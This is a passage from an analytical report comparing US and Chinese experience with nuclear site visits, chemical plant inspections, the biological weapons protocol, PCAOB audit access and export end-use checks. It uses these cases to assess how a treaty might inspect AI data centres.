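There are also signs of interest in site visits. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), CNN reported in October that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, and a source said that China had raised the idea first. Senior Chinese officials denied to the Arms Control Association that they had proposed it, according to *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). In *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), the Shanghai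 news site Guancha distinguished reciprocal visits, which it presented as a way to build trust, from three-way disarmament talks, repeating Beijing's view that such talks are unfair, unreasonable and unworkable.

Guancha also mentioned that China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries around its retired 816 nuclear plant in Chongqing in March. This was a modest gesture because the plant never went into operation and tourists can visit it. Visits to working laboratories would be much stronger evidence of a change in attitude.

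### Beijing's case for secrecy

China's main argument for staying out of three-way talks is that its arsenal is much smaller. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at about 600 warheads, with more in production. Beijing also points to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The government's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) says that each country should decide for itself how transparent to be. It also says that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present, and calls the no-first-use promise China's most practical form of transparency.

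Chinese strategists have also long argued that a small arsenal is safe only if an enemy cannot find it. Suppose one country has 100 missiles, its rival has 1,500, and inspections reveal the locations of 90 percent of each arsenal. A perfect surprise attack on the known locations would leave the first country with 10 missiles, which might be too few to deter an attack, and the second with 150, which would clearly be enough. The same degree of transparency therefore reduces the weaker country's security more.

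Critics reply that secrecy also hides a build-up. In 2021 American researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 300 missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts, none of which Beijing had announced. *New White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* (Federation of American Scientists, 2019) noted that China's 2019 white paper gave almost no detail about its nuclear forces. The 2025 white paper was China's first statement of nuclear policy since the expansion became public, according to *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"* (University of Padova Human Rights Centre). But it does not commit China to limiting any particular weapon, as *Arms control* (Table.Media, 2025) pointed out. Inspectors also cannot verify a promise about first use in the way they could verify the number of silos or warheads.

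Secrecy protected China's nuclear force when it was small, and it also allowed China to enlarge that force without having to explain itself. But protection becomes a weaker reason for secrecy as the arsenal grows. If protecting the force were the only reason, China could be more open with 600 warheads than it was with 300, but it has not become more open.

### Which objections would apply to a data centre

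| China's objection | What it concerned | Would it apply to an AI data centre? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence should not trigger a visit | Inspection | Yes, for suspected undeclared sites |
| Rivals could outvote China | Inspection | Yes, if a council must approve the visit |
| Inspectors could spy | Inspection | Yes, especially if they read records and code |
| A small arsenal must stay hidden | Weapons | Only where the site does military work |
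| The largest arsenals must shrink first | Weapons | Possibly, as a demand about computing power |
| No first use makes numbers less important | Weapons | No clear equivalent |

China's objections to inspection itself would apply most easily to AI, but mainly to challenge inspections. If the United States claimed satellite evidence of a hidden AI cluster in Inner Mongolia, Beijing would probably repeat what Sha said in Geneva. A scheduled visit to a declared Alibaba data centre would not require foreign intelligence or a vote, and China has accepted such visits at its civilian nuclear sites and chemical plants. On this record, Beijing distinguishes harmless sites from sensitive ones rather than rejecting foreign inspectors everywhere, as the bargaining theory predicted.

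The fear of spying is harder to dismiss. A nuclear inspector at Qinshan accounts for uranium and learns little else, but an inspector who reads job logs could learn who China's most important computing customers are. Even counting serial numbers could be awkward, because it might reveal Nvidia chips that reached China in breach of US export rules, a risk with no parallel in the test-ban talks.

The argument for hiding a small nuclear arsenal does not apply well to AI data centres. Large data centres are visible from space, and a company can still use its chips after their location is known. But American companies control far more advanced computing power than Chinese ones, so Beijing could still demand that the largest holders go first, arguing that equal limits would be unfair until the Americans had cut back. Negotiators would have to deal with that objection separately from inspections,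 because it concerns the treaty's limits.

The Geneva talks also suggest that procedural safeguards might win China's consent. China signed the test ban after the United States agreed to require four more votes on the 51-member council to approve an inspection, even though China had lost on intelligence and on delay. Such safeguards are a fairly small concession for the other side. An AI treaty would also need a different rule for taking effect, because one that required dozens of named countries to ratify it first could leave its inspectors unable to carry out inspections, as the test ban has for 30 years.

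## Chemical plant inspections in China and the United States

China opened only a few chosen sites to nuclear inspectors, but it cannot choose which of its chemical plants the OPCW visits. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same thresholds and access rules for Chinese and American plants, though Congress wrote exemptions for American sites. State-owned and private companies run nearly all of these plants. No other treaty has sent inspectors to so many commercial sites in both countries.

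### Counting the inspections

The convention sorts chemicals by risk. Schedule 1 covers weapons agents and their closest ingredients, which only a few laboratories may make. Schedule 2 covers chemicals such as thiodiglycol, which industry uses in fairly small amounts, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Most declared sites make none of these chemicals, but produce large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals with equipment that could also make more dangerous ones.

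In a position paper for the Chemical Weapons Convention's 2023 review conference, China (2023) described itself as the member with the most declared and most inspected industrial facilities. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) lists 1,450 declared plant sites for 2022. Of these, 1,390 were active enough to qualify for inspection, about 28 percent of the world total. The declared total had barely changed since 2014, when it was 1,425, according to China's annual report *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*. Of the 2014 facilities, 38 handled Schedule 2 chemicals, 176 made Schedule 3 chemicals and 1,211 were ordinary plants.

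The OPCW had carried out 467 inspections in China by the end of 2016, but 107 of them concerned chemical weapons that the Japanese army abandoned there in 1945. Beijing has good reason to welcome those visits, because they document a problem that Japan has to clean up. The other 360 were industry inspections. That number reached 475 by April 2023, and the OPCW marked the 500th in 2024, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

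The United States has received far fewer inspections than China. The OPCW had inspected American industry 67 times by February 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). The bureau, which escorts the inspectors, held a ceremony for the 100th inspection in November 2008. Its *FY 2022 Annual Report* lists 10 inspections in the fiscal year to September 2022, and its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* lists 14 in the following year. A 2025 Commerce Department filing, *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, gives a more recent annual figure of 21.

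| Country and period | Industry inspections a year | Declared plants | Share inspected each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2016 | 28 | 1,425 | 2.0 percent |
| China, 2018–2022 | 15 | 1,450 | 1.0 percent |
| United States, 2000–2006 | 11.7 | 640 | 1.8 percent |
| United States, fiscal 2022 | 10 | 518 at most | 1.9 percent or more |
| United States, fiscal 2023 | 14 | 617 at most | 2.3 percent or more |
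| United States, 2025 filing | 21 | 654 at most | 3.2 percent or more |

The last three rows use the number of forms that American companies filed. Every declared plant files at least one form a year, but some plants file several and trading companies file too. There are more forms than plants, so the true share is higher than these rows show.

The pandemic reduced inspections in both countries. China received 75 industry inspections from 2018 to 2022, including 15 in 2022. The other 60 are about what it would receive in two normal years, based on 28 inspections in 2016 and 31 in 2017. While its borders were nearly closed in 2022, China agreed to a temporary arrangement under which the OPCW visited 14 Schedule 2 plants and one Schedule 1 laboratory. China says it also opened five temporary entry points and admitted teams during public holidays. The American total for fiscal 2022 was also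 low, and the OPCW completed only 71 percent of its budgeted inspections in the first three quarters of that year.

In recent years, an American chemical plant has probably been about twice as likely to be inspected as a Chinese one. China's claim to be the most inspected country is therefore misleading about individual plants, although it is true of total inspections. By the end of 2017, China had received 11 percent of the world's industry inspections.

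### Why large countries get fewer visits per plant

The convention limits how many Schedule 3 and ordinary plants the OPCW may inspect in one country each year, so this gap is not a sign that China kept inspectors out. The limit is three plus 5 percent of the country's declared plants of these types, or 20, whichever is lower.

A country with 40 such plants can receive five visits, which covers 12.5 percent of its sites. For a country with 600, roughly the American number, the formula gives 33 visits, but the limit is 20, so inspectors can reach 3.3 percent. China declared 1,387 plants for 2014. The formula gives 72 visits, but under the same limit inspectors can reach only 1.4 percent.

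China appears to have hit this limit in 2016, when inspectors visited seven Schedule 3 plants and 13 ordinary ones, 20 in all. They also visited eight of China's 38 Schedule 2 plants, or 21 percent. The limit does not cover Schedule 2 plants, which the OPCW selects by risk. The worldwide rate in 2018 was also 21 percent, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019). For ordinary plants, China's rate was 1.1 percent and the world's was 4 percent. One year of data is weak evidence, but it suggests that Chinese plants get normal scrutiny where the national limit does not apply.

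A site's location also affects its chance of inspection, because the convention requires inspections to be spread fairly around the world. In 2018 Asia had 58 percent of the sites open to inspection but received 42 percent of the inspections. Latin America had 5 percent of the sites and received 11 percent.

The OPCW gives priority to ordinary plants it has never visited, and it expects the number of countries that still have such plants to fall from 50 to 30. The remaining countries, including China with its more than a thousand ordinary plants, would then receive more visits. China has proposed counting a plant as uninspected again once enough years have passed since its first visit, which would give plants in other countries priority again. The proposal serves China's interest in limiting visits to its own plants, but there is also a reasonable case for returning to a plant that nobody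 has checked for 15 years.

### How the two governments prepare their plants

In China, 17 government agencies meet to coordinate the treaty work, including receiving inspectors. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles the daily work through an office that serves as China's National Authority. Provinces have their own implementation bodies, and so do cities and counties with a lot of chemical industry. These officials train plant managers and check their declarations online. They also issue the permits a company needs to build a plant for controlled chemicals or to make, import or export those chemicals. A manager who embarrassed these officials in front of foreign inspectors would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

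Companies often struggle to tell whether a product counts as a declarable organic chemical, so China's National Authority compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 such chemicals, cross-checked it with the OPCW, and published it in 2019.

American officials also coach their companies. By February 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security had made 81 visits to help plants prepare, and its teams arrived before the inspectors to plan routes and cover sensitive equipment. Six to eight officials usually attended each inspection, along with an FBI agent, as Congress requires, so a company could easily host more American officials than foreign inspectors. The bureau has since planned smaller teams.

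Preparation seems to have made inspections cheap. In 1999 the bureau expected each one to cost a company about $53,000, but the average was about $24,000 by 2006, and *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* puts the cost at $11,928. The government spends about twice that to host each visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Hosts Ceremony Marking Completion of 100 Industry Inspections* (2008) stated that no company had reported losing confidential business information by the 100th inspection. Companies might not notice a leak or might not want to report one, but this is still a fairly good record.

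China's published figures do not separate state-owned plants from private ones, so it is hard to establish whether the two have been treated differently. The OPCW's criteria for selecting sites do not depend on ownership. Half of the 28 industry inspections in China in 2016 took place in Jiangsu and Zhejiang, two coastal provinces with many private chemical firms. Inspectors have therefore almost certainly visited both kinds of company, and there is no public case of either kind turning them away.

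That absence is limited evidence because the OPCW does not publish results by country. The statement that every inspection confirmed China's compliance comes from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and the American bureau says much the same about American plants. The worldwide results are more useful. In 2018 the OPCW achieved its inspection aims at all 241 industrial sites it visited, so no company in any country prevented inspectors from achieving those aims. Inspectors recorded issues requiring further attention at 13 of the sites.

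The Chinese military admits inspectors too. China's declared Schedule 1 sites belong to the military's Institute of Chemical Defence, which studies protection against chemical attack. The OPCW also made a technical visit there in June 2019. Such a laboratory is sensitive, but China knew what it was accepting when it joined the treaty, which names the activity, limits the quantities and requires the inspections.

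For AI, the most useful part of this system may be the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which runs it and also regulates Alibaba Cloud and other data-centre operators. Its officials already know how to receive foreign inspectors at short notice, and its local offices can put pressure on a reluctant manager. The ministry has much less experience with inspections that involve state secrets.

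### The late American start

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997, and members had 30 days to declare their industrial sites. China says it filed on time. In the United States, Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued its regulations on 30 December 1999. The United States filed in March 2000, nearly three years late, and inspectors entered their first American commercial plant that May. Inspectors had already been visiting plants in other countries, and the owners of those plants could fairly complain that their American competitors were exempt.

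American chemical companies did not cause the delay. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the largest producers, had advised the negotiators on how to inspect a working plant and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. Its members had a commercial motive, because from 2000 the convention would bar trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that had not joined. The association warned that staying out could cost American firms up to $600 million a year in exports. After Iraq's use of poison gas in the 1980s, the industry also wanted to separate itself from chemical weapons.

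The US delay was close to what Putnam called involuntary defection. The President wanted to comply and the largest companies agreed, but the domestic process was slow. Beijing needed only a decision by the Standing Committee and an order to its ministries. China's companies were ready first on the one occasion when both governments had to open their companies to the same inspectors.

In the first 18 months of inspections in the United States, the government and the inspectors disagreed several times about how much of a plant the treaty entitled inspectors to see. Much depended on where a company drew the boundary of its "plant site", because a narrow boundary meant less to inspect. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that site tours and written guidance on boundaries resolved these disputes. China may have had similar disputes, but it describes only cooperation in its public reports.

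Both governments are now open to fewer inspections at some of the same plants. Manufacturers have increasingly replaced older flame retardants with phosphorus compounds that fall under Schedule 2, and these now account for 60 to 70 percent of all declarations under that schedule. China wants the OPCW to review the risk and inspect such plants less often. In July 2023 the United States told the OPCW's governing council that it also wanted a risk assessment and would consider reducing inspections (United States, 2023). China has also asked for less "arbitrary discretion" in judging inspection results and less disruption to production. A Chinese chemical company would ask for the same things, so Beijing does seem to give some weight to its firms' costs, as the earlier model allowed. Officials who have to host the inspections would also benefit from having fewer of them.

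### The *Yinhe* and challenge inspection

Routine visits have gone well partly because they don't involve accusing anyone. In July 1993, six months after China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention and four years before it took effect, the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a ship owned by the Chinese shipping group COSCO, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, and under American pressure the ports on its route refused to let it dock. It waited outside the Persian Gulf for about three weeks. President Jiang Zemin told the Americans that the chemicals were not on board, but they did not accept his assurance.

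The two governments eventually agreed to the search at the port of Dammam. Saudi Arabia was formally in charge and the Americans only advised, so China could say that it had not submitted to an American inspection. Sha Zukang, later the test-ban negotiator, represented China. The searchers opened the containers bound for Iran and then, because the Americans insisted, the rest of the cargo. On 4 September all three governments signed a report that confirmed Jiang's assurance. The US government said it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources, and refused to apologise or pay compensation.

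The inspection cleared China, but COSCO lost weeks of business over a dispute in which it had no say. Chinese officials have mostly concluded from the episode that a powerful country can halt another's trade on bad intelligence and pay nothing for the mistake, rather than that a fair inspection is the best answer to a false charge.

The voting rules of two treaties suggest how Beijing's position on inspections hardened. Under the chemical convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. China signed that text before the *Yinhe* affair. In the test-ban talks afterwards, it fought to require that treaty's council to approve each inspection by vote. China had already been wary of challenge inspections during the chemical negotiations, so the *Yinhe* was not the only cause, but it gave Chinese diplomats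 a concrete case, which they found more persuasive than a general appeal to sovereignty.

China still treats routine checks and accusations differently at the OPCW. It admits the organisation's inspectors to its factories, but it has voted against the OPCW budget every year since 2018 because the budget funds a team that identifies who used chemical weapons in Syria. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that the convention does not authorise such a team.

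The convention contains one partial remedy for a false accusation. If a state abuses its right to request a challenge inspection, the council must consider whether that state should bear some of the cost. The rule is untested because no state has requested such an inspection. An AI treaty could go further and make the accuser compensate the company for lost computing time when inspectors find nothing. This might reassure Beijing, but it would also discourage some true accusations.

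### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The United States has also rejected inspections outright. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Negotiators in Geneva spent more than six years on a protocol to add declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. In March 2001 their Hungarian chair, Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text of about 200 pages. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the text and that further changes would not help.

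In its reports for both 2022 and 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the protocol would not have increased confidence in compliance, would have put national security and confidential business information at risk, and would have removed barriers to proliferation, by which it meant largely export controls. An objection from George W. Bush's first year in office was therefore still official policy under a Democratic president.

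The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the drug industry's main trade group, opposed routine visits and wanted strict limits on investigations. A drug company's valuable knowledge often lies in a particular strain of microbe or the conditions for growing it, and an expert visitor might learn a good deal from the layout of the equipment. Companies also feared that the public would take any investigation as a sign of guilt.

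Opponents of the protocol argued that visits would find little. Chemical inspectors can compare the amount of thiodiglycol entering a plant with the amount used or left over, because the chemical does not multiply. But a few living cells can grow into a large batch within days, and a plant can sterilise its tanks before inspectors arrive. Supporters replied that visits would still make cheating riskier and more expensive. The draft had already made a major concession to companies by letting the country being visited decide how much access to give. This made the protocol easier for industry to accept, but it also strengthened the American argument that it would not catch anyone.

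The US government had secrets of its own, so opposition from drug companies may not fully explain why the protocol was blocked. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ production plant in Nevada, both for defensive research. Officials who knew about such projects had reason to dislike visits, whatever the industry thought.

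China's position was more ambiguous than its later statements suggest. It supported a protocol in principle but was wary of intrusive visits. During the talks it sided with Iran, Pakistan and others who wanted looser export controls and more technology sharing in return. After the American announcement, China expressed regret and called for the talks to resume. It has supported a binding protocol ever since, at little risk to itself, because American opposition has kept inspectors out of Chinese laboratories too. In December 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to study new measures, including legally binding ones.

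### How far the chemical precedent reaches

Chemical and drug companies in the same country took opposite views of inspection. The chemical firms stood to lose exports if their country stayed out, and most of what inspectors would see was familiar technology. Thiodiglycol, for example, has been in industrial use for more than a century. The drug firms faced no such trade penalty, and inspectors would have come close to what made those firms profitable.

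A cloud company that rents out chips resembles a chemical producer. Chips have serial numbers and do not multiply, so inspectors can count them much as they measure the contents of a tank. An AI developer is closer to a drug company, since its training methods are its main secrets and anyone with access can copy a model's weights in hours. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and Huawei do both kinds of work, and each could without contradiction accept visits to its server halls but oppose visits to its laboratories. If an AI treaty included a trade penalty like the one in the chemical convention, such as a ban on selling advanced chips to countries outside the treaty, companies that need foreign chips, like Alibaba, would have a reason to support inspection.

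Some of the chemical system's methods would transfer quite well to AI inspections. American export rules let companies show most controlled data to OPCW inspectors without a separate licence, although technology on the military list still needs the State Department's approval. China could write a similar exemption into its new controls on AI technology. When inspectors analyse a chemical sample, "blinding" software can limit the instrument to what they need to check and keep the rest of the sample's composition confidential. Verification researchers want hardware that would let inspectors check a training run with similar limits. The early American disputes about plant boundaries would probably recur, since a company could describe a row of linked buildings as one data centre or as six.

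The rules for selecting chemical plants to inspect would work poorly for AI sites. Chemical inspectors can visit as few as 1 or 2 percent of a country's plants each year because there are thousands of sites and most pose little risk. An AI treaty would cover far fewer sites, and missing even one could matter a great deal. Limiting inspections with the formula used for chemical plants would also affect the two countries unevenly. If the United States declared 100 large AI sites and China declared 40, inspectors could visit eight American sites (8 percent) and five Chinese ones (12.5 percent). China has argued about such percentages at the OPCW for years and would quickly notice the difference.

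AI companies would also face higher inspection costs than chemical companies. A chemical inspection costs an American firm about $12,000. Pausing a cluster of 60,000 chips for an hour would cost $120,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so operators would insist on checks that run while the machines keep working.

Chemical trade records give reason not to expect countries' declarations to match. In 2017, after two decades of practice, importing and exporting countries still reported materially different amounts for 546 of the 829 larger transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, or 66 percent. China attributes such gaps to differences in how countries collect their figures, and the gaps are too common for cheating to be a likely explanation. Chips should be easier to track than liquids because they have serial numbers, but smuggled chips do not appear in export declarations.

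## Foreign regulators' access to Chinese companies' records and sites

Inspectors enter Chinese chemical plants under a treaty, but American regulators have had to negotiate for access to Chinese companies. Their longest dispute with Beijing was over audit papers and directly involved Alibaba and Baidu.

### The dispute over audit papers

A company that sells shares to the public hires an accounting firm to check its accounts. The accountants record their work in audit papers, which may include contracts, bank confirmations and notes of interviews with managers. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect accounting firms that do this work. The board covers any firm that audits a US-listed company, wherever the firm is, and it works in more than 50 jurisdictions.

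Beijing kept the board out for more than a decade. Chinese officials objected to a foreign agency inspecting firms on Chinese territory and argued that audit papers could contain state secrets. In July 2011, shortly before talks in Beijing, the board's chairman promised "accelerated efforts" to settle the matter, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A full agreement took another 11 years. In the meantime, The Accountant reported, the two sides considered building trust through "observational visits", in which each would watch the other inspect.

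The two governments gave the accounting firms conflicting orders. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market and oversees the PCAOB, brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the big international accounting firms for refusing to hand over papers about clients suspected of fraud. The affiliates replied that Chinese law forbade it. An SEC judge ruled against them in 2014. The four largest settled in 2015 for $500,000 each, after China's securities regulator had begun to pass on some of the papers. The affiliates had strong commercial reasons to cooperate with the SEC, so their refusal is weak evidence of what they wanted.

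In December 2021 the PCAOB reported that it could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Linklaters' *SEC finalizes Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act rules* counted 35 such firms on the mainland and 28 in Hong Kong. According to the board's report, quoted in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021), the main obstacle was that Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing audit papers before the board saw them. Other countries had similar legal requirements, yet the board had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. China's secrecy rules therefore did not rule out access, and Beijing had chosen not to complete an agreement or not to carry one out.

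By then the United States could make a much stronger threat. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government had kept the PCAOB from inspecting its auditor for three years in a row. The law firm Davis Polk noted that the ban could begin in 2024 and threatened over 160 companies, together worth about $1.5 trillion.

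Beijing changed its position within two years. In April 2022 its securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials should lead any on-site inspection by a foreign regulator. On 26 August the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US-listed companies, signed a protocol with that regulator and China's Ministry of Finance. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said it was the first time China had made such detailed and specific commitments (Gensler (2022), in *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations*).

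The board set three tests for complete access, which the PCAOB (2022) described when it announced the protocol:

1. The board alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities.
2. Inspectors can see complete audit papers, with nothing blacked out, and keep what they need.
3. Inspectors can interview and take testimony from anyone who worked on the audits.

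An AI inspectorate could use almost the same tests, applying them to data centres instead of audits and to job logs instead of audit papers.

### The first inspection

The board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022 to inspect two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. They selected eight audits, starting with three at one firm and two at the other, then adding one at each, and a final one after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day. The PCAOB (2022) stated that it had deliberately chosen the kinds of audit that Beijing had previously put off limits, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries.

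Inspectors read thousands of pages on site. To test the agreement, they asked for document transfers halfway through and at the end, and Chinese authorities met both deadlines. The board had given China a list of witnesses on 22 August, four days before the signing, and it finished taking their testimony on 11 November. China's securities regulator had been supplying documents for three other investigations since April, so Beijing had evidently decided to cooperate some months before it signed the agreement.

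According to Yiu, in *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms' audit records*, the inspection in Hong Kong was the first for which Beijing had let audit records leave the mainland. The location suited both sides because the Americans could see the records and no foreign inspector had to work on the mainland, where pandemic rules were still strict.

The US government said the deal gave the PCAOB direct access with no exceptions. Beijing emphasised that documents would pass through Chinese regulators and that Chinese officials would "take part in and assist in" interviews, a phrase from the Chinese regulator's explanation quoted in Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*. Xie, Zhu and Li (2022) reported in *Exclusive-China sends regulators to Hong Kong to assist U.S. audit* that about 10 Chinese officials joined the inspection. One of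 their sources said that the PCAOB works with local regulators in much the same way elsewhere. British officials also escort chemical inspectors, so an escort is weak evidence of obstruction. It could still discourage a witness, especially one who expected to keep working in China.

The choice of companies was more contentious. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* warned that China might use its role to keep sensitive state firms out, and noted that the first batch included no state firms managed by the central government. But Xie and colleagues later named China Southern Airlines, which belongs to a centrally managed group, among the companies selected. The board does not publish its selections, but these reports suggest that the Americans examined the audit of at least one large state-owned company.

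Reuters had earlier named Alibaba as one of the companies, and the September report added GDS, which runs data centres for Chinese internet firms. American inspectors have therefore probably read files about a Chinese data-centre operator, though only about its finances. Audit papers might include a lease or an invoice for servers, but they wouldn't show what customers ran on those servers.

Davis Polk expected that audited companies would help decide whether the information they gave their auditors contained state secrets. If a company withheld information from its auditor, inspectors could read the auditor's complete file and never learn of it. Inspectors of AI firms would face the same problem if they relied on records a company had prepared for them instead of the original logs.

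On 15 December 2022 the board announced that it had complete access and withdrew its 2021 findings. CFO Dive reported that its chair, Erica Williams, said this was not "a clean bill of health" for the firms. Her caution was justified, because the board's first reports, published in May 2023, described serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits.

In November 2023, the PCAOB fined PwC's Hong Kong firm $4 million and its mainland firm $3 million because more than a thousand employees had shared answers to internal training tests. Before 2023, its largest fine against a Chinese firm had been $50,000. Both cases came directly from the 2022 inspections, according to *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* (Williams, 2023). Beijing did not withdraw its cooperation when the inspections led to penalties. The firms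 that the board inspected in 2022 and 2023 audited 99 percent, by market value, of the US-listed companies with Chinese or Hong Kong auditors.

### Alibaba stayed and the state-owned companies left

The SEC added Baidu to its list of companies at risk of delisting in March 2022 and Alibaba in July. Each said it would try to remain listed in both the United States and Hong Kong, but neither could hand over its auditor's papers without Beijing's approval. Both also prepared to lose their American listings, since a Hong Kong listing would give their shareholders somewhere else to trade.

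On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They were PetroChina, the refiner Sinopec, its subsidiary Sinopec Shanghai Petrochemical, the aluminium producer Chalco and China Life Insurance. The ride-hailing company Didi had left the exchange in June after a Chinese investigation into its listing, but none of these five was publicly in trouble with Chinese regulators.

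The five companies said they were delisting from New York because of the cost. Few of their shares traded there, less than 1 percent of capital in PetroChina's case, and a listing requires a lot of paperwork. This is plausible, since the German companies BASF and Bayer left the same exchange in 2007 for similar reasons. If delisting cut the value of the New York shares by 10 percent, a company with 0.5 percent of its shares there would lose 0.05 percent of its total value, while a company with half its shares there would lose 5 percent. But the companies had borne the costs of listing for years, so cost does not explain why all five announced their delistings on the same day.

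Many observers suspected instead that Beijing wanted to keep the companies' audit papers from US regulators. An oil company's files might reveal its reserves or what it supplied to the armed forces. In July 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that China was planning to sort US-listed companies into three groups by the sensitivity of their data, though the Chinese securities regulator denied it. The timing fits this explanation well. But delisting did not fully protect secrets, because the PCAOB could still ask for audit papers from the years when a company was listed.

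A third possibility is that the companies left before the United States could delist them. The trading ban was at least a year away, but China's three telecoms groups had already lost their New York listings in 2021. The sanctions on Russia in early 2022 would have made any state-owned oil company think about its exposure to American finance.

China Southern Airlines and China Eastern Airlines announced in January 2023 that they would delist from the New York Stock Exchange. The PCAOB had declared its access complete a month earlier, which removed the immediate threat of a ban, so fear of the audit law cannot explain their departure. Secrecy explains it only partly, because American inspectors had reportedly just examined China Southern's audit. The best explanation is probably that Beijing wanted its state-owned companies to be less exposed to American regulators and the companies had little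 to lose by leaving. No public document establishes that Beijing ordered the exits.

Alibaba had far more shareholders and capital at stake in New York than the state-owned companies that left, so they differed in both foreign exposure and ownership. The exits fit the bargaining theory's prediction about foreign exposure, but they cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of ownership. The contrast with Alibaba therefore does not mean that state-owned companies are more secretive by nature.

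### The doubts of 2026

The audit agreement has lasted, but American officials have begun to question how well it works. SEC chair Paul Atkins told the Senate Banking Committee in February 2026 that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026) quoted him as calling the matter "one of the main issues" for the board.

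Some of the concern is about companies that avoid Chinese auditors altogether. In a 2025 speech, a PCAOB board member said that about 70 companies from mainland China had listed in the United States so far that year, and that audit firms outside China audited most of them (PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors*). The board can inspect an auditor in New York or Singapore more easily than one in Shanghai, but an auditor outside China may rely on people in China to do the checking. In December 2025 the PCAOB punished an American audit firm whose failings included poor supervision of an unregistered firm in China. An AI treaty would have a similar weakness if a Chinese company could train its models in a third country that had not joined.

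In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a deputy finance minister in Beijing (China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026)). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that this was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB and that the American side had repeated its condition of complete access. The inspections have therefore moved from Hong Kong to the mainland.

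The threat behind the agreement also became stronger in December 2022, when Congress cut the period of obstruction that triggers a trading ban from three years to two. The board must review its access at least once a year, and at the end of 2025 it had no finding of obstruction in effect, according to PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. China has complied with the agreement for four years, even though relations between the two governments were often very bad.

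### End-use checks on American goods

Exporters need a licence to send many advanced American goods to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security carries out end-use checks, in which officials visit the stated buyer to find out whether it received the goods and uses them as promised. The officials might ask to see a machine, compare its serial number with the export papers and question staff about its purpose. The bureau completes more than a thousand of these checks worldwide each year.

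In most countries, American export control officials can arrange a visit directly with the company. In China, they have to go through the Ministry of Commerce, under an understanding the two governments reached in 2004. An American export control officer in Beijing sends the ministry a request. If the ministry agrees, it sets a date with the company and sends its own officials along. Even a company that wants the visit has to wait until the ministry is ready.

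In 1997 Congress required the US government to check every American computer above a certain speed that was exported to China and some other countries. Officials completed hardly any of the checks in China in the first year, and the law gave Beijing no reason to help them.

In February 2022, after the pandemic had stopped checks in China for about two years, the Commerce Department put pressure on the companies by adding 33 Chinese organisations to its Unverified List. Suppliers can still export to a listed company, but they can no longer use the exceptions that let some goods go without a licence, and the buyer must sign a statement about how it will use the goods. Suppliers often stop selling to a listed company to be safe.

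Two of the 33 were subsidiaries of WuXi Biologics, a private company that makes drugs under contract, often for American clients. It had imported controllers for the vats in which it grows cells, as well as some filters. Its shares fell by more than 20 percent in Hong Kong before it halted trading. The company said the pandemic had delayed a routine check. It plainly wanted the inspectors to come, and it was hurt by a delay that it could not end. In the earlier model, it belonged in the row where only the firm is willing.

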